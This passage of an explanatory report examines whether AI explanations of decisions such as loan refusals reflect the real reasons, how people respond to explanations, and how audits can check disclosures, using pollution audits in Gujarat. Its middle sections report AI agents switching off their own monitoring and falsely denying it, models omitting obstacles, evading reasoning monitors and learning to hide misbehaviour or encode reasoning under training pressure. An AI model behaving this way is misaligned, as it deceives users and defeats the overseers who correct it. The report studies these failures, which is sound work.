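One pair of explanations shows where such an advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her employer. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on how recently she had joined, while Sonnet's emphasized her low pay for someone of her age and education. The researchers then changed the case so that she had been at the company longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet still predicted that she would leave.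 All five predictors got both answers right when they had each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

Models' own explanations have a small but real advantage over those written by another model family. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another family's, so the other family's explanations provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. The share was even higher for the other families. Predictors apparently learned mostly how a reasonable decision-maker would reach the answer, which a model can describe without knowing how the decision was made. That part of the benefit would be least reliable when the real reason was unreasonable, such as a postcode.

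The gain also depends on who reads the explanation. The two strongest predictors improved by about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. All five tended to expect the model to change its answer when it would not, and the explanations reduced this error. One predictor wrongly expected a change in 35% of such cases without an explanation and 18% with one. The explanations are useful to a reader, but part of the gain comes from correcting the reader's own tendency to expect changes.

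### Explanations that misled every predictor

In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The smallest models had the highest rates, and the leading models had a rate of around 7%. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, though the count may include some cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation. If the 7% rate held for a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year, about 7,000 letters would mislead readers about how the model would treat someone similar.

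In the clearest example, from the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can carry on into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and women have matching occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, explaining that keeping the current course is generally preferable to swerving into people. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that carrying on would kill four women and swerving would kill four men. GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also appealed to a principle against taking active measures to harm people, then swerved after the swap.

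Either answer might be defensible, and so might the principle, but the principle can't have decided both cases. The first explanation gives a reader no reason to suspect that gender mattered. Noticing that requires seeing the second case, and a person affected by a decision rarely sees a second case.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of its prediction about a woman's income. It predicted that a white manager who had never married earned over $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, but when the researchers made her black and divorced, the model predicted that she did not earn over $50,000. Because they changed both at once, the example doesn't show which one mattered.

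Despite these examples, the wider data do not support the conclusion that models systematically conceal prejudice. In the income questions, changes to education and occupation were more likely than other changes to produce a misleading explanation, but changes to race, sex or age were not. The explanations seem to have been least reliable about how the models used the facts most relevant to the task. Still, explanations of the moral dilemmas were the least useful for prediction, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes. For the dilemmas, every Gemma model's explanations made predictions worse.

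The test measures whether an explanation matches the model's behavior, not whether the decision was right. GPT-5.2 was correct in about two-thirds of the cases that had a known answer, so a reader could learn to predict its mistakes. The questions had two possible answers, and the test gave the models no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons. All 18 models are now about a year old or more.

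### People learned less than the predictors did

Refusal letters go to people, and programs may be poor substitutes for human readers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question, the answer from GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023), and a follow-up question. They guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up, first without seeing its explanation and then after seeing it.

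Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 5% by the formula above. With about 700 guesses in each condition, that is about 14 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Meanwhile, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The volunteers' notes suggest that explanations helped some of them when they found a rule they could apply to the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not covered, they often had to guess. Others guessed correctly at first, then changed their minds because of a persuasive detail. One reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, the model would also call police work dangerous.

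Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models. The weaker one's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The models could decline to guess and people could not, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The language model's predictions agreed with the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, when a coin toss would agree half the time on yes-or-no questions. So explanations that score well with language models as readers won't necessarily teach people much. The study was small and its explanations came from an old model, so explanations from newer models may help people more.

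### Whether the trace is a better source

So far, reasoning traces have not proved more informative than explanations in showing why a model made a decision, although a regulator might reasonably prefer them because the model writes them before the answer and not as a message to the customer. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations were consistently better for prediction than traces in the Qwen models, whose full traces they could obtain. Traces averaged 722 words and explanations 135, so the deciding factor was probably harder to find in a trace. Hong and Roth also found no clear advantage for step-by-step reasoning over a justification written afterwards.

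A trace can also contain bad reasoning and still end in the right answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined this with school arithmetic problems, where a program can check each step, and found that correct answers often came with invalid traces, especially on harder problems. An applicant given such a trace would be reading an argument that could not have produced the result.

Developers value traces mainly because they help to catch misconduct. A monitor, usually another AI system, reads an agent's trace and flags any planned misconduct. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that catching misconduct this way does not show that traces are faithful. A monitor needs only a sign of trouble in the text, which can appear even if the rest of the trace has little to do with how the model works. A trace may also be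 faithful without helping a monitor catch anything. A lender could truthfully report that its monitor catches nearly every misbehaving agent, but this would not be evidence about whether its refusal letters give the real reasons.

Reasoning traces have recently become less useful even for monitoring. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. It could complete many more tasks without writing a trace and was much better at controlling what its trace contained when asked to. Google found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its traces were still legible. Anthropic reported a slight increase in control for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model that can control its trace could learn to use this ability to mislead, though it won't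 necessarily do so.

Better behavior does not guarantee better explanations. OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it acts more as people intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious kinds of misbehavior. Astra may well behave better than Sol but be harder to understand.

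No leading developer publishes results for all three kinds of unfaithful trace. Developers are also reluctant to give outsiders the raw traces, partly because competitors could use them to train their own models. A lender that buys access to a commercial model may therefore get only the explanation, with no trace to check.

### When agents report on their own work

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, routinely report to their users what they have done. These reports are simpler than explanations of decisions, and users can often check them against the files the agent changed.

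In October 2026 OpenAI described two incidents in its coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on October 3 an agent switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team while repairing some software. Someone had earlier told the agent not to send messages during a search of the company's chat history, and it treated that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other incident, which OpenAI discovered on October 6, an agent was moving a program and removed its monitoring to match another version of the code. It then falsely told the user that it had left the monitor in place.

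The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the model in the first case as GPT-6.1 Sol and the one that made the false denial as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the behavior. It thought the agents might have been pursuing a harmless task too persistently, rather than trying to escape monitoring.

OpenAI published these incidents because something had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents misreport their work. But they do show that one of the most capable models available could give a false account of its own recent action during an ordinary job. The user would have been equally misinformed whether or not the model meant to deceive.

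The agents' traces were more revealing, showing that both had considered whether to keep the monitoring. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI's report printed extracts of agents' reasoning alongside plain-language translations. An investigator with the trace could see what the agent had weighed, whereas the user had only the denial. Traces may therefore be worth keeping as evidence, even if explanations are usually better for predicting decisions.

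A month later OpenAI reported a more ordinary failure. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle to their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests a deployer's instructions can affect how candid a model is.

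An omission of this kind could make a refusal letter misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a lender's model can't open an applicant's latest payslip, uses last year's income instead and refuses her. The letter reads, "Your recorded income of $2,100 a month is below our minimum." She could have fixed this by resending the payslip, but she has no reason to think the lender never saw it. This example is only an illustration, since OpenAI's tests concerned agents at work, not credit decisions.

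The system card also warns about relying on traces to catch such failures. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

### What training rewards

The best evidence that training can make a model's account of its reasoning misleading comes from experiments on reasoning traces, several of which *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* summarizes. In 2025 Baker and colleagues penalized a model for bad reasoning in its traces. The model kept exploiting flaws in the scoring of its tasks, but its traces now looked harmless. When McCarthy and colleagues penalized particular strings of text, a model learned to express the same reasoning in coded form. In 2026 Haskins and colleagues trained models only on documents that described a monitor, and the models learned to leave their misbehavior out of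 the trace.

These experiments concern misconduct in traces, so applying their results to letters is an inference, but the mechanism would be similar. If a regulator fined lenders whenever a letter gave a postcode as a reason, and a developer trained its model to avoid the fines, the easiest change for the model to learn might be to stop mentioning postcodes while still using them. The lender's letters would then do better by the regulator's measure but would be false.

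Training can also make explanations more faithful. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method in which a second model reads an explanation and predicts the first model's answer to a changed question. Training on the result would reward explanations that help the second model predict correctly, regardless of how they sound. The first model might learn to describe its behavior better or to change its behavior to fit the description, and an applicant would benefit either way. But the improvement might not extend to kinds of changes left out of training, which for a lender could include a change of postcode.

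Ordinary training does not seem to have damaged explanations so far. Mayne and colleagues tested successive versions of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish copies from different stages of training. Its explanations generally became more useful during the later stages, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. One exception was a stage that taught some of the models to answer without extended reasoning. This evidence covers only one family of models, whose developers were not trying to make explanations pass a legal check.

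Unlike the researchers who ran these tests, a deployer that has to justify its refusals has reasons to prefer certain answers. Mayne and colleagues leave open how faithfulness in a harmless setting relates to faithfulness when a model has an incentive to conceal something. No study appears to have followed a model's explanations over years of compulsory use, while lawyers revise the instructions, checkers reject some letters and developers retrain the model on the results. Repeating the prediction test on the same deployer's letters each year could reveal a decline in faithfulness, provided the changed cases included the reasons the deployer would least like to give.

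## Testing explanations on the people who receive them

A deployer can test its explanations by showing them to people. The easiest test is to ask whether an explanation seemed clear and fair, but the answers are poor evidence that people learned anything from it. An explanation can raise people's trust in a decision without improving their understanding of it, and sometimes even a reason that gives no information can raise trust.

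### Reasons with nothing in them

The best-known experiment on empty reasons took place at a library copying machine in New York. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had a stranger approach each of 120 people about to make copies and ask to go first. The favor was small if the stranger had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the stranger had more.

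| Reason the stranger gave | Agreed to a small favor | Agreed to a large favor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The reason "I have to make copies" tells the listener nothing, because everyone at a copying machine has to make copies. It worked as well as a real reason when the favor was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favor was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to familiar wording out of habit until a request requires some effort from them, and then they consider what it means.

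Other papers had cited the study 1,514 times by 2024, according to *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), but its evidence is weaker than that suggests. Each small-favor group had only 15 or 16 people, so the difference between 60% and 93% is only five people. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication, Folkes found that people agreed less often when the stranger gave a reason within the stranger's control, so they must have been listening to at least some of what the stranger said.

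Someone who has been refused a loan has a lot at stake, like the people asked for a large favor, so she will probably notice that "does not meet our current lending criteria" is not a reason. People with little at stake, such as the user of a free app or an employee who approves a hundred refusal letters a day, are more likely to accept an empty reason.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on software. They asked 30 people to plan meals with a nutrition app for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten of them got no explanations from the app, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

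Eight of the ten people with empty explanations felt they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six who had real explanations and two who had none. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without them did. These numbers are tiny, and the empty text also said that the recommended meal would give the best result, which may have persuaded some people by itself. Still, in a satisfaction survey, people would have rated the empty text about as highly as the real one.

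Bad explanations can lower people's trust in an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people bogus explanations for an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won, and fewer of them followed the AI than people given no explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of image-recognition software when its explanations made little sense to them. A fluent false explanation may be more dangerous than a clumsy one. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

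### Accepting wrong advice

Researchers have done many more experiments on people who use an AI's advice to make decisions than on people who receive those decisions. The experiments on decision-makers matter here because many deployers rely on an employee to catch the AI's mistakes. The tasks in these experiments also have right answers, so researchers can see whether an explanation helped people tell good advice from bad.

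*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

| What came with the AI's answer | People who accepted a correct answer | People who accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
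| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. They also made people much less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. When the answer was correct, 28% said they would ask one, compared with 71% of those who saw no explanation. On a seven-point scale, people rated the justification for correct answers at 5.52 and for wrong answers at 5.51. A company that judged its explanations by those ratings could not have told which ones supported wrong answers.

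The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so how often participants accepted wrong answers is a poor guide to everyday use. Comparing the rows is more useful. Sources helped people accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. For example, one wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A model that writes more consistent explanations could therefore make its mistakes harder to notice.

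*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. Explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overruled wrong advice was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles. People given AI advice with an explanation performed about half a standard deviation better than people with no help. But they performed only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given the advice alone, which would put the average person with an explanation ahead of about 54% of those with the advice alone. In the best-conducted studies, the benefit over advice alone was 0.05 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Feature attributions, counterfactuals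 and examples did not differ significantly. Haag measured only whether people classified cases correctly, so these results don't show which kind of explanation would best help a rejected applicant decide what to do next.

Explanations have helped in some settings. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. A partial explanation, which left them some of the work, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, explaining an AI's general logic to experts helped them judge their own ability, and they then made better choices about which tasks to delegate to it.

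Designs that encourage people to deliberate can reduce their reliance on wrong advice and still get worse ratings, according to a summary of earlier research in *Is That Clear?* (2026). *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, found that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it and less likely to use the evidence behind its verdict. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

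Asking people to predict the AI's answers isn't a reliable substitute either. Gajos, Glassman and their co-authors found that neither this test nor ratings of trust and preference predicted how well people made actual decisions with the AI's help. So a high simulatability gain, the measure from the previous section, doesn't show that a borrower or employee will decide better after reading the explanations.

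### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people decide before they see the advice, so that they can't just agree with it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking people whether two photographs showed the same person. In the last of three experiments, 86 people had help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In some rounds they saw the AI's answer from the start, and in others they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs.

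When people answered before seeing the AI's advice, they kept a correct answer 84% of the time if the AI wrongly disagreed, and kept a wrong answer 41% of the time if the AI rightly disagreed. Overall, they did about as well as when they saw the advice from the start. Deciding first made them more attached to their answers, which helped when they were right and hurt when they were wrong. It also didn't help when a person made the same mistake as the AI, because there was no disagreement to alert them.

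In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) suggest having a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues simulated this method with existing data from ten sets of experiments, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. It beat the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises one person, in all ten, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. Compared with AI advice that came with an explanation, it did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, all from a task on which people alone were barely better than chance.

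When the AI was right and a person had reached a different answer, that person accepted its advice only 34% of the time, while a second person working independently agreed with the AI 71% of the time. The second person was worse at rejecting the AI's wrong answers, but the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. The method takes more labor because it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

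Several of the new laws let people request human review of an automated decision. These results suggest that the reviewer should look at the case before reading the software's decision and explanation. A reviewer who starts with a persuasive refusal letter is in the same position as the people in Kim and colleagues' experiment, who accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation.

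### Fewer appeals

Few experiments test how an explanation affects someone who has received an unfavourable decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study of 859 British adults, which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced in November 2026. Participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked in general, another how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third got no explanation.

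On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. People who received an explanation still leaned toward appealing, but less strongly. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

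The explanations may have made people better informed. Someone who learns that a court used a sensible procedure has less reason to suspect a mistake, and dropping a hopeless appeal saves money and worry. The researchers also found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and respect has value even if it doesn't change the result. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes correcting errors from treating people with dignity as reasons to let them contest a ruling. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in earlier experiments, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, that people considered AI judges fairer if they got a hearing and could understand the decision.

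The other interpretation is that the explanations pacified people. People can't judge from a general account of how the AI works whether the ruling in their own case was right, yet such an account reduced their intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the case itself. Someone who wrongly loses a case and gets the same explanation may be just as reassured and give up an appeal that would have succeeded.

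The published scores fit both interpretations. To tell them apart, a study would have to give some participants a ruling with a mistake that the explanation reveals, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. If explanations inform people, participants who receive them should appeal less often against sound rulings and more often against faulty ones. If they appeal less often against both, the explanations are pacifying them. The participants also only imagined losing, and people who have actually lost a home or custody of a child may read the explanation differently.

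A court or lender can't tell these effects apart by counting appeals, and fewer appeals save it money either way. If it keeps whichever wording produces the fewest appeals, it may end up with letters that discourage people with a good case from appealing.

### Questions with right answers

A better test is to give people the document and ask them factual questions about it. Lacko and Pappalardo, two economists at the FTC, did this with American mortgage forms in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007). They tested 819 people who had recently taken out a mortgage. Each participant received documents for imaginary loans, either on the forms that lenders then had to use or on a prototype that brought the main costs together in one place. Participants kept the documents in front of them while they answered, so they didn't have to remember anything.

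With the existing forms, people answered 61% of the questions correctly on average. About a third could not identify the interest rate, half could not identify the loan amount, and nearly nine in ten could not find the total up-front charges. Two-thirds did not realize they would pay a penalty if they refinanced within two years. With the prototype, the average rose to 80%, and it improved both for borrowers with good credit and for those with poor credit.

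The same economists had already shown that a sensible-sounding disclosure can fail such a test. The federal housing department had proposed making mortgage brokers tell borrowers how much lenders paid them. Lenders that dealt directly with borrowers would not have to disclose a similar figure. In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004), Lacko and Pappalardo tested the proposed disclosure on more than 500 recent mortgage customers. The figure was true, and borrowers might well have said they wanted to know it, but it confused many of them and led some to choose a more expensive loan because it made a cheap loan from a broker look costly.

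In 2010 Congress told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to combine two overlapping sets of mortgage forms. The bureau and its contractor, Kleimann Communication Group, revised drafts over several rounds of interviews with borrowers and lenders, then tested the new forms against the old ones with 858 people. According to Kleimann's *Know Before You Owe* (2013), people using the new forms answered about 29% more questions correctly than people using the old ones. Lenders have had to use the new forms since October 2015.

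The contractor had helped design the forms it tested, but using questions with fixed answers gave it less room to favor its own work than a satisfaction survey would have. The test conditions were easier than real ones, since nobody was waiting for a signature and the new forms weren't mixed in with the 50 or so documents that Ben-Shahar describes. The scores therefore measure what borrowers can learn from the forms if they read them, but not how many borrowers would read them in practice.

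### One target for each message

An average comprehension score can hide a serious failure. If everyone understands eight of the ten important facts on a form, the average is 80%, even if one of the two facts they miss is a penalty. The FDA's guidance *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) avoids this problem by advising companies to list the most important messages on a label before testing it and to set a target for each one, with higher targets where a misunderstanding could hurt someone. It also recommends including people who read poorly in the test.

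Many of the questions describe an imaginary customer. An interviewer might hand over the label and ask whether a man who has a stomach ulcer and takes blood thinners can use the drug. To answer, the participant has to find the warning and apply it, which is harder than agreeing that the label is clear. The FDA took the unusual step of writing a model label itself for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. It tested the label on more than 700 people and published it in 2019 for manufacturers to use. Standard text like this is much better than ordinary boilerplate because somebody has checked that people can follow it.

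People may repeat an instruction correctly without being able to use it, which is also a weakness of repeat-back in medical consent. Davis, Wolf and colleagues (2006), in *Literacy and Misunderstanding Prescription Drug Labels*, asked 395 patients about labels on prescription bottles. Among those who read poorly, 71% could correctly state the instruction "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily," but only 35% could show how many tablets they would take in a day.

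People who pass a test on one label may still be unable to combine its information with another's. Wolf, King and colleagues (2012), in *Risk of Unintentional Overdose with Non-Prescription Acetaminophen Products*, asked 500 patients to show how they would take common painkillers. With a single product, 24% exceeded the safe daily limit of 4 grams, and 46% did so with two products containing the same drug. Patients using two products had to add up the doses, much as a rejected borrower has to make sense of a letter that lists both the lender's reasons and the factors behind her credit score.

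For a refusal letter, the questions could be just as concrete. After reading the specific letter about the delivery van, a participant should be able to say which figure the applicant should check, whether she would get the loan if her repayments fell to $1,050 a month (she wouldn't), and whether they would have to fall below $1,000 (they wouldn't). The standard letter wouldn't give participants enough information to answer any of these questions. Participants could still answer all three correctly after reading a letter that gave a false reason, so somebody also has to check that the stated reason is true.

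### When people understand and nothing changes

Even a clear message may not change what people do. *Are Information Disclosures Effective?* (Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg, 2017) reports a randomized trial with a large number of indebted credit-card holders in Mexico. Some received a prominent statement of their card's interest rate. Others received warnings meant to correct overconfidence, or comparisons with other cardholders. The researchers used the bank's records to track the customers' debts, missed payments and account closures.

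The interest-rate message had no detectable effect, and the warnings and comparisons had modest effects at best. The researchers repeated the exercise at other banks and with different messages, and examined disclosures that Mexican law required, with similarly discouraging results.

The trial measured behavior, so it can't show why the messages failed. Some customers may have thrown them away, and others may have understood the rate but had no savings and no cheaper lender. A better-written message would help the first group only if they opened it, and it wouldn't help the second group.

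A refused borrower may be in a similar position. If her letter says she must cut her repayments by $150 a month and she can't afford to pay off any debt, she would be refused again next year. The letter may still save her the trouble of reapplying, or show her that the lender had the wrong figure. A deployer that counted only successful second applications would miss both benefits. It could also count how many people found an error in their data, asked for a review, or won one, and compare those numbers between groups that received different letters.

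## Audits that check whether a disclosure is true

A borrower can understand a refusal letter and still be misled if the stated reason is false. Audits are the usual remedy, but the auditor's report is also a disclosure and can become a formality for the same reasons as the letter.

How well an audit works depends largely on five choices. The first is who picks the auditor, because an organization that picks its own will tend to pick a lenient one. The second is who pays, because an auditor who wants the same work next year has a reason to please the payer. The third is whether the auditor samples paperwork or the thing the paperwork describes. The fourth is whether someone repeats part of the auditor's work to see if the report was truthful, which is called a back-check. The fifth is whether a bad finding leads to a penalty, publicity or nothing.

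The best evidence on these choices comes from a randomized experiment with pollution audits in India. Most of the other evidence comes from comparisons over time, and one famous result from such a comparison has been largely discredited.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced outside audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the wastewater and the chimneys, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

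The system had serious safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also bar auditors who filed false reports.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and hardly used them. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't acting on them.

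The researchers and the regulator tested a different system at 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose about half of the plants at random and put them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the others went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
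- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

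To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. This put pollutants as different as dust in a chimney and ammonia in waste water on the same scale. They averaged the results for water and air separately, then took the mean of the two averages. An auditor whose readings all matched the back-checks scored zero.

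Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the legal limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

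"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust, but the back-checks found that 59% did. A reading just below the limit is convenient to invent because it takes no effort and doesn't look suspiciously good. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

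Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. The researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits and found that the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network the four economists belong to, puts the drop at 28%. Nearly all of it was in water pollution. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because a few very dirty plants under the old rules strongly influenced the average. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard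 deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. This is probably because the regulator rarely took severe action against plants slightly over the limit, so they had little to fear from an honest auditor. It threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

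The new rules also didn't get more plants to file reports. About 30% of plants under the new rules submitted no audit in each of the two years, compared with 26% in the first year and 36% in the second under the old rules. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. This is the same problem as the missing notices in New York, and better auditors can't solve it.

### Why no single part gets the credit

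The plants under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment shows only that the package worked. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of the parts would work alone. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors gain business from a reputation for leniency, which works against the back-checks. Randomly assigned auditors won't take real measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. An auditor whom nobody checks can keep a higher fee and go on inventing numbers.

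The evidence about individual parts is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus for accuracy began in the second. Plants under the old rules showed no such jump. This is good circumstantial evidence that the bonus mattered, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing, and something else may have changed with the new year.

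The evidence on back-checks alone is more tentative. When the colleges began their surprise visits to plants under the old rules, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at other such plants. In the cost inequality from the first section, a back-check raises the chance of being caught, and the firms apparently realized quickly that someone might check their work at those other plants too.

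The researchers ruled out higher income alone as the reason auditors became honest. Firms that worked under both sets of rules had the extra income at every plant they visited, but they still reported less pollution at the plants that had hired them.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warn that two years is a short test and that auditors might eventually collude with the people who back-check them.

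### What governments copied

Gujarat adopted the reforms across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits a plant. It also says plants pay a fixed price. Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State* reports that the new guidelines also require someone to double-check auditors' work. Nobody appears to have repeated the original measurements to see whether auditors stayed honest after the researchers left.

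In August 2025 India extended outside environmental audits to the whole country, but its rules are less clear about who picks and pays the auditor. The *Environment Audit Rules* of the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require auditors to be assigned by "a random assignment method". Yet their list of auditors' tasks includes audits assigned by the "project proponent", the company that runs the project. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. A new agency must monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties don't include repeating any measurements.

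Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can hire the external auditors who check their compliance. The rules forbid auditors from having other business or family ties with the companies they audit. This is a useful safeguard, but the old Gujarat system also had sensible restrictions on auditors, and they didn't remove the main conflict of interest. State pollution boards may also struggle to act on honest reports, because nearly half of their posts were vacant in March 2025 and they often depend on other authorities to close a plant.

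### Letters from the securities regulator

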